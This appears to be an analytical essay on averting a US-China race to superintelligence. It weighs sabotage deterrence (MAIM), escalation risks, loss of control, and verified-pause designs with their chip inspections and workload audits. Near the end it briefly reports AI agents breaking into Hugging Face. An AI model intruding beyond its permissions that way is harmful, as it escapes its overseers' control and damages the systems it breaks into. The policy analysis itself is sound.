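If success is worth 100 and the project costs 10, sabotage has to be at least 90% likely to work before the government gives up. If the rival also threatens a punishment that would cause a loss of 80 whenever it stops the project, such as attacks on unrelated targets, the required chance falls to 50%. MIRI describes this choice as one between deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm in response. Denial is usually less likely to escalate, but here it may not work without punishment.

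Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. That government would have to spend money on protection instead of research, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing inspections. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest doctrine that slows a race to superintelligence but doesn't reliably prevent it.

The attacker also has reasons to hold back. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sabotage was also not enough to stop that programme, since the United States went on to bomb Iranian nuclear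 sites in June 2025.

Delaney, who is sympathetic to parts of the argument, has put numbers on it:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones hold | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | 70% |
| China attacks and delays American development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

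Together these give a chance of about 25% that events follow the doctrine and about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but if they are reasonable, there is cause for worry, because the dangerous outcome is two-thirds as likely as the intended one.

### Keeping a limited attack limited

Escalating in steps is meant to give a rival time to reconsider, but this works only if the rival understands each step as a warning. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The simulation wasn't about AI, and signals in a crisis over AI would be even harder to read.

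Covert sabotage is especially ambiguous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the victim does not need to know who was responsible, because the fear of failure deters it anyway. That may be true when sabotage is meant to deny a rival success, but it cannot serve as a warning unless the victim knows who is giving it. If a training run failed, its developer might blame a software fault, criminals, a domestic rival or the AI itself. In another exercise from RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants playing senior US officials faced a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents and chose incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 could help to clear up an accident, but a government that had carried out covert sabotage would be unlikely to use it to admit responsibility.

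Time pressure adds to the danger. If a superintelligent system could block any later attack, as Mazarr expects, the country that was behind would have to attack before its rival finished building one. A government unsure how close its rival was to finishing would be tempted to attack early. Mazarr quotes a warning from Rehman and colleagues about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

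MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the situation in which a nuclear attack on either superpower would bring devastating retaliation, but the two work quite differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | Threat of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching an attack | Making too much progress |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What stability requires | Weapons that survive an attack | AI projects that stay vulnerable |
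| Effect of the response | Almost certain devastation | A delay of uncertain length |

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution and a retaliatory force that can survive a first strike, and find most of them missing or doubtful for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test because MAIM relies on pre-emption rather than retaliation. They are right that some of the seven features don't apply.

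But relying on pre-emption is the doctrine's most serious weakness, because it encourages states to act hastily when they are uncertain. A state whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can wait when a warning is unclear, because it can still retaliate later. Under MAIM, a state that waits may lose its only chance to act. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would be needed for only a few years, until inspections made deterrence more stable, but those could be the years when governments know least about each other's progress.

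The comparison also leaves out the nuclear weapons that both countries still have. If James Fearon is right that these weapons would deter an attack even by a country with superintelligence, the follower has much less reason to risk war to stop the leader. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) offers some support, finding that physics still keeps the seas far from transparent, which helps missile submarines hide. The risk of losing control of an AI system would remain a reason for sabotage, since the threat of nuclear retaliation offers little protection against a system that nobody commands.

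The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a bleaker argument that deterrence would collapse if the first mover gained a huge advantage, because each country would rather launch an unsafe system than let the other finish first. This argument assumes that the losing country can do nothing in response and that defeat is worse than a shared catastrophe. As the game-theoretic models show, states that fear catastrophe more than defeat have reason to hold back if they expect their rival to do the same.

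### Whether the years before advanced AI are the most dangerous

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the main danger, which bears on the risk of preventive attack. Kreps sees the most danger in the uncertain period before AGI, which she compares to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects AGI to help by predicting how an adversary would interpret a threat or a blockade. Brundage worries more about speed and warns that a state might feel forced to strike first if it thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

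The dispute is partly about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which would make the uncertain period very long. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then fits Brundage's forecast much better. If the uncertain period is already short, racing to shorten it further saves little time and leaves less time for inspections and crisis communication. Fear of sabotage would also give developers a new reason to hide their progress, which weakens Kreps's case for a fast but open race.

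Karl Mueller suggests in the same volume that states can prevent attacks on their AI projects by protecting them, threatening retaliation or offering reassurance. Mazarr builds on protection and reassurance in Resilient Equilibrium, his alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch Chinese progress closely, keep up its own, disperse and defend its data centres, and prepare its infrastructure for AI-enabled attacks. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want the United States to concentrate on surviving the transition, whatever course it takes, instead of winning the race or restricting it.

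These strategies are less likely than MAIM to start a war, and their defensive measures are useful even if the other side does not cooperate. But Mazarr's strategy depends on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If one country suddenly pulled ahead, the other would have little reason to trust a promise of restraint. Better defences also would not slow a reckless developer, and they would remove one of the few ways an outsider could stop it by making its data centres harder to sabotage. MIRI would keep the threat of force but move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily than a model's abilities.

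## A verified pause between the United States and China

In Gan's scenario, a leader can pause alone for only 12 months, but two countries that pause together can stop for longer and use the time for safety research. The chance of catastrophe would be 27% with a 12-month pause, 7% with a joint pause of 24 months, and 2.3% with one of 36 months. These figures assume that both countries keep to the pause, and that the first to finish its AI afterwards ends the danger from the other's. Without the second assumption, the chance would still be 79% after a 24-month pause.

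The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in 2026 falls far short of a verified pause. But two groups of researchers have described in detail what an agreement might contain.

### Two designs for an agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario of Plan A, the plan its authors recommend. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models in data centres that both governments can audit, but the models must stay below a capability ceiling that the two countries raise together. In 2035, when models match the top human experts, the countries stop raising the ceiling until 2040 and use those models to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

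Four researchers at MIRI, the institute that favours halting advanced AI, drafted a stricter treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would limit the number of operations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal. For further training of models that already exist, the limit is 10²³.
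- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the training run in writing.
- Below 10²², nobody needs permission.

The draft sets a low limit on training computation. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times the limit, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 500 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

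| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Capability, through a shared and rising ceiling | Training compute, and research into better methods and chips |
| Who inspects | Each government audits the other's data centres | American and Chinese inspectors, supported by a joint technical body |
| Answer to violations | Cheating is meant to be visible and to put the cheater's own computers at risk | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
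| How the pause ends | A planned restart in 2040 | No fixed date, possibly after decades |

According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Plan A would have each country regulate its own companies while the other checked the results. Each country's newest computers would be on territory the other could reach, so a country that broke the deal might lose the machines it needed to benefit from breaking it.

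The MIRI draft relies more openly on force. If other measures fail, it allows any member to disable a project that is heading for superintelligence, and the others promise not to retaliate. This puts the threat of sabotage inside a treaty whose members have at least agreed on what is forbidden. But a nuclear power might not keep its promise after an attack on its data centres.

Both designs have weak procedures for making decisions. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China initially form an executive council that acts only by consensus, and the council must approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site. Each country could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, and a suspicious government would have to rely on its own spies and its right to use force. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a similar objection to Plan A, which explains at length how governments would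 see each other's computing but has no real procedures for making decisions. For example, the two countries might disagree about whether a model is safe enough to justify raising the ceiling.

### How far to go before stopping

The two groups disagree most about when to stop. Plan A allows developers to build models as capable as the best human experts, because its safety research depends on those models. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research.

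*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the main reason for stopping early, which is that a pause is harder to verify once a dangerous model exists. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, so inspectors then have to watch small groups of chips as well as large ones. Deleting the model doesn't solve the problem, because no government can prove to another that it has destroyed every copy. Barnett also helped write the MIRI draft, so the two works don't support each other independently.

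Plan A would keep the models in heavily guarded data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, explains that guards would search everyone who entered or left, and network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Such slow connections may make the models hard to use. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte. For a copy of that size to take 20 years, a data centre could send out only about 13 kilobits per second, or a few hundred words per second. Larger models would take longer to copy, so connections could be faster, but any increase in useful output would also make theft easier.

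An earlier pause gives up more of AI's benefits. Under the MIRI draft, people keep the AI they have, and the technical body can exempt projects such as medical tools and self-driving cars. Plan A would pause later, when AI reaches the level of top experts, and expects far greater benefits, including cures for diseases and a yearly dividend for citizens that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Those figures are extremely speculative, but they show why Plan A prefers a later pause.

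The United States would lose its lead under both designs. Scher and colleagues list this among the downsides of their treaty. Astral Codex Ten presents it as a reason for China to sign Plan A, since an enforced tie is better for China than losing. In Gan's model of a joint pause, by contrast, each country stops where it is, so the gap between them remains. Washington would presumably prefer that, but Chinese strategists have good reason to refuse such a freeze. To reach a deal that both would sign, the United States would probably have to give up at least part of its lead in return for less danger. An official who thinks loss of control is unlikely will consider that a bad bargain, however good the inspections are.

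### How inspectors would check a pause

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify, because developers can't build frontier models without it. Inspectors would start with the buildings that house the chips, then count the chips and find out what they were used for. They would also have to track research and look for anything the other side had not declared.

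*Declaring data centres.* Each government lists its AI data centres and what they contain. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for this and covers any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s, working at a realistic speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, would need a week to reach the amount of computation that requires approval and two years to reach the amount that is illegal. Intelligence agencies can already check much of the list. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

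To count chips, inspectors would compare the serial numbers in each building with the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and Huawei, and follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. This depends mostly on access rather than technology. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them. China's growing domestic industry makes this harder because inspectors would need to enter Chinese factories too.

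*Auditing workloads.* Inspectors then have to find out whether declared chips are training a new model or only running an old one, which engineers call inference. They could do this in several ways:

- *Slow connections.* Chips that train a large model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one. If inspectors replace the fast cables between them with slow ones, the chips can still serve customers but can't do much training.
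- *Outside measurements.* Power use, heat and network traffic all give clues about what chips are doing.
- *Repeating the work.* The operator keeps a record of every job, and inspectors rerun a random sample to see whether the results match. If an operator falsified 100 entries and inspectors repeated 3% of all entries, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one.
- *Features inside the chip.* A chip could report its own location and activity, or stop working without permission from both governments.

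None of these is ready to use against a determined state. Barnett writes that monitoring mechanisms need to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Plan A estimates that the technology could be ready in one to two years, while Scher and colleagues expect secure features inside chips to take two to five. Until then, they would rely on inspectors who stay at the site, and chips that nobody could monitor would have to be switched off. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a post from the team behind the plan, lists equipment for limiting chips to inference among the things that still need to be built. Cost seems a smaller obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that each new data centre would cost 0.1% to 1% more.

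Auditing also risks leaking secrets. For a medium-sized training run, the MIRI draft requires a developer to show the technical body all its training code and data. Staff could view this material only under supervision, and inspectors could not take away storage devices. But the body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to both Washington and Beijing, which would alarm any company with valuable methods. The problem is worst at military data centres, where the draft allows lighter inspections and where a government that wanted to cheat would naturally do so. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers verification workable for some kinds of agreement but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. A pause on training is easier to check because it mostly concerns large buildings.

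*Opening research to inspection.* Inspectors can't tell from a count of chips whether researchers have found a way to need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 people do technical work at the top AI companies and that only a few hundred are critical. Officials from both countries could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some laboratories. Plan A would instead make research public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* sums up the hope as "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Governments know how to conduct interviews, but nobody can reliably tell whether a researcher is lying. The Plan A team would like better lie detectors, and AI auditors that can examine private records and report only violations.

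Tracking researchers gives states a new reason to watch their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse such powers but argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also note that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts what people may publish about nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply if superintelligence is close, but otherwise people would be watched for an uncertain benefit. Plan A raises a stranger worry about power, because it would eventually give AI systems final control over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to set policy. The handover would wait for confidence that the systems share human values, which Plan A says could come around 2040.

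### What a hidden project could achieve

The search for undeclared sites would draw on spies, satellites, electricity records and informants. The MIRI draft offers informants asylum and protects their families.

Plan A estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar figure, about 99%, for the share of compute in large data centres that governments could declare. Plan A then assumes the worst case, in which China hides the other 1.5% and uses it for the most dangerous military AI it can build. Plan A calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

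These are judgements. The same post on further work describes the modelling of covert projects as a best guess with substantial uncertainty, and notes that team members had different intuitions. Gan's model offers a rough check. In that model, the speed of a country's own research rises with the square root of its compute, so a project with 1.5% of the usual compute would run at about 12% of the usual speed. Hiding four times as many chips would only double that speed. An error in the chip count would therefore have a less than proportional effect, but the estimate could still be badly wrong if a hidden project found a much more efficient way to train models.

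### Gan's agreement game

Even good inspections have drawbacks, and a country will accept them only if the agreement's benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Gan uses a game between the two countries to work out when that is true. Each country either pauses or secretly advances. Each values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4, which the two share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2.

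| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses and its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. With monitoring, a country that discovers a secret advance in time will restart its own development, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. A cheat therefore ends up with 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating stops being worthwhile when:

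1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5, which means p is at least 32%.

That chance depends on how hard inspectors look and how long they have. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the number of months before the discovery comes too late. The chance of a discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so reaching 32% requires:

m ≥ 0.383/w

In Gan's example, monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m. Pausing together instead of racing raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept monitoring if m is above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

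If the follower secretly advances, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the leader. That time shrinks during the pause, even though neither side's models improve, because both countries keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating in the second year has far more compute than one that starts on the first day, and it reaches the level where the leader stopped sooner.

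| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring each country must pay for | Payoff left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18, a monitored pause is still worth slightly more than a race, which is worth 1.0, but by month 24 the pause is worth less. The catch-up time passes the critical value of 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, according to Gan, neither country would choose to pay for enough monitoring.

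### What slows the clock

The date is sensitive to the terms of the agreement and to conditions outside it.

| Change to the example | Last month at which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

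Cheaper monitoring helps because each country can then afford more of it. The example pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 the planned restart would come before a cheat could catch up, so the pause doesn't collapse at that point. The benefit of cheaper monitoring is a strong argument for funding verification research now, and Harack also expects such research to make agreements cheaper and less threatening to security.

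Safety research helps by making the pause itself safer, provided both countries must do the same amount and can verify it. In Gan's example, the chance of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth 2.6, cheating is less tempting, and each country will give up more to protect the agreement. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, so the pause can last longer even though the follower's catch-up time is unchanged.

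A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up faster. It could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and the pause could not begin unless monitoring became cheaper. American chip controls may therefore make a pause easier to keep, though they also give China a reason to distrust one.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The minimum level of monitoring in the game also provides weak security, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. It is deterred only because the gamble isn't worth it, which would do little to reassure a rival that doubts its judgement. Cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country 5.2 payoff units, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

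Greater danger doesn't always make a pause easier to sustain either. When Gan uses the much higher risk from the main scenario, racing looks so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

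### The clock and Plan A's five years

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, but in Gan's main example a pause can hold for only 18.9 months. Taken at face value, the game suggests that Plan A's pause would fail before the end of its second year.

However, in Gan's model, a country that cheats uses its whole research programme. In Plan A, almost all the chips are in audited data centres, so a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. If inspectors also track every new chip, the hidden stock can't grow much, and the secret project would progress more slowly for as long as the inspections work.

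The growth of compute would matter more if a country broke the agreement openly. Its rival would know at once, but both would have enormous numbers of chips ready to use, and a delay of a month or two in responding could be decisive. Plan A increases this danger by letting compute grow quickly to benefit the economy. The MIRI draft lets the executive council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, to stop countries from building up the means for a sudden sprint. Plan A could include the same rule, but it would then produce less of the wealth it is meant to create.

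### Progress that needs less compute

A cap on compute works only while dangerous models need a lot of it, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls to a third each year, while Barnett cites estimates of yearly improvement from 3-fold to 60-fold. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the MIRI draft's limit in about four years at the slowest of these rates and in little more than one year at the fastest.

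This is why the draft restricts research as well as training. It treats new training methods as potentially dangerous knowledge and lets medium-sized training runs use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty would probably fail within a few years without such a rule, but the rule is the hardest part to enforce because a few people can work on a new idea with ordinary computers, and inspectors would struggle to detect them.

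In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter argued that Plan A does nothing to stop researchers from discovering and publishing a far more efficient method. Others answered that the plan does try to slow such progress, and that most of these improvements need a lot of compute anyway. The whole plan depends on that second claim. If it is wrong, Plan A's openness becomes a weakness, because anyone with hidden chips could read about the discovery. But secrecy would also be risky, as another commenter pointed out, because if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

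Plan A also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S, which one supporter in the discussion took to mean a delay of more than 25 years. A co-author of Plan A wrote that Plan S might even be better.

### How a pause should end

Countries will hesitate to enter a pause if they can't see how it ends. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for models in earlier treaties, including the START nuclear treaty, the 1922 limits on warships and the Paris climate agreement. None of them includes conditions that, once met, would end the treaty altogether. They mostly set out how a country may leave.

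Finke grades possible conditions for relaxing a limit by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily the parties can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether they have precedents. A fixed date is easy to verify but arrives whether or not AI has become safe. Progress in safety research reflects the danger much better, but experts don't agree on how to measure it. Waiting for a period without AI accidents is open to manipulation, because someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident.

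Finke therefore recommends a compromise in which the limits would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave earlier with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one.

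Finke's version is weak if the parties disagree, because a government that wants to resume development can reject every proposed condition, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to end. The MIRI draft has no end date, and because its executive council works by consensus, either country can keep the limits in place forever. A country that wants to leave must give a year's notice and then ship its AI chips abroad or destroy them. This protects everyone else, but a government that fears being trapped may never sign. Finke's version is easier to join, and the first few years of safety research may be worth having even if the limits don't last.

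Plan A argues against a longer pause partly because it expects the agreement to decay. The START treaties held for a few decades, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years. A longer pause would also give a hidden project more time, and chips and training methods would keep improving. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's authors see about a 48% chance of the deal collapsing or being seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were the same every year, it would be about 28% over the five-year pause. Their individual estimates of the chance that Plan A happens at all range from 3% to 15%. Friedman argues that a plan can't be tested against politics by assuming the political change it needs. That is a sound objection to Plan A as a forecast, but its design could still be useful if a crisis made leaders want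 such a deal.

### How governments could lose the option

Waiting for such a crisis is risky because some of the conditions for a pause may not last. Barnett sorts the ways of losing the option to pause by how hard they are to reverse. Governments that refuse inspections can change their minds, and companies that lobby against limits can lose influence. Chips are difficult to track down once they have spread through smuggling and small buyers, and developers who know how to train one model across many small sites are difficult to stop. A discovery that makes training cheaper is almost impossible to undo, and so is the release of a dangerous model's weights to the public.

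Nobody knows where the point of no return lies, so Barnett advises governments to act early. Some evidence suggests that time is short. The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models because the models available in August 2025 didn't seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and employees of frontier companies warned that automated AI research might be close. If today's models can already do much of that research, a treaty would have to control how people use them as well as the training of new models.

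Barnett's recommendations are more modest than either treaty. Governments would find out where AI chips are, keep chipmaking in a few places, fund better monitoring, require developers to report what their models can do, and talk to each other. None of these steps would stop anyone from building AI, and the United States could begin most of them without China. But tracking chips and keeping chipmaking equipment in few hands would also strengthen American export controls, so Beijing might see preparations for a shared pause as another attempt to hold China back.
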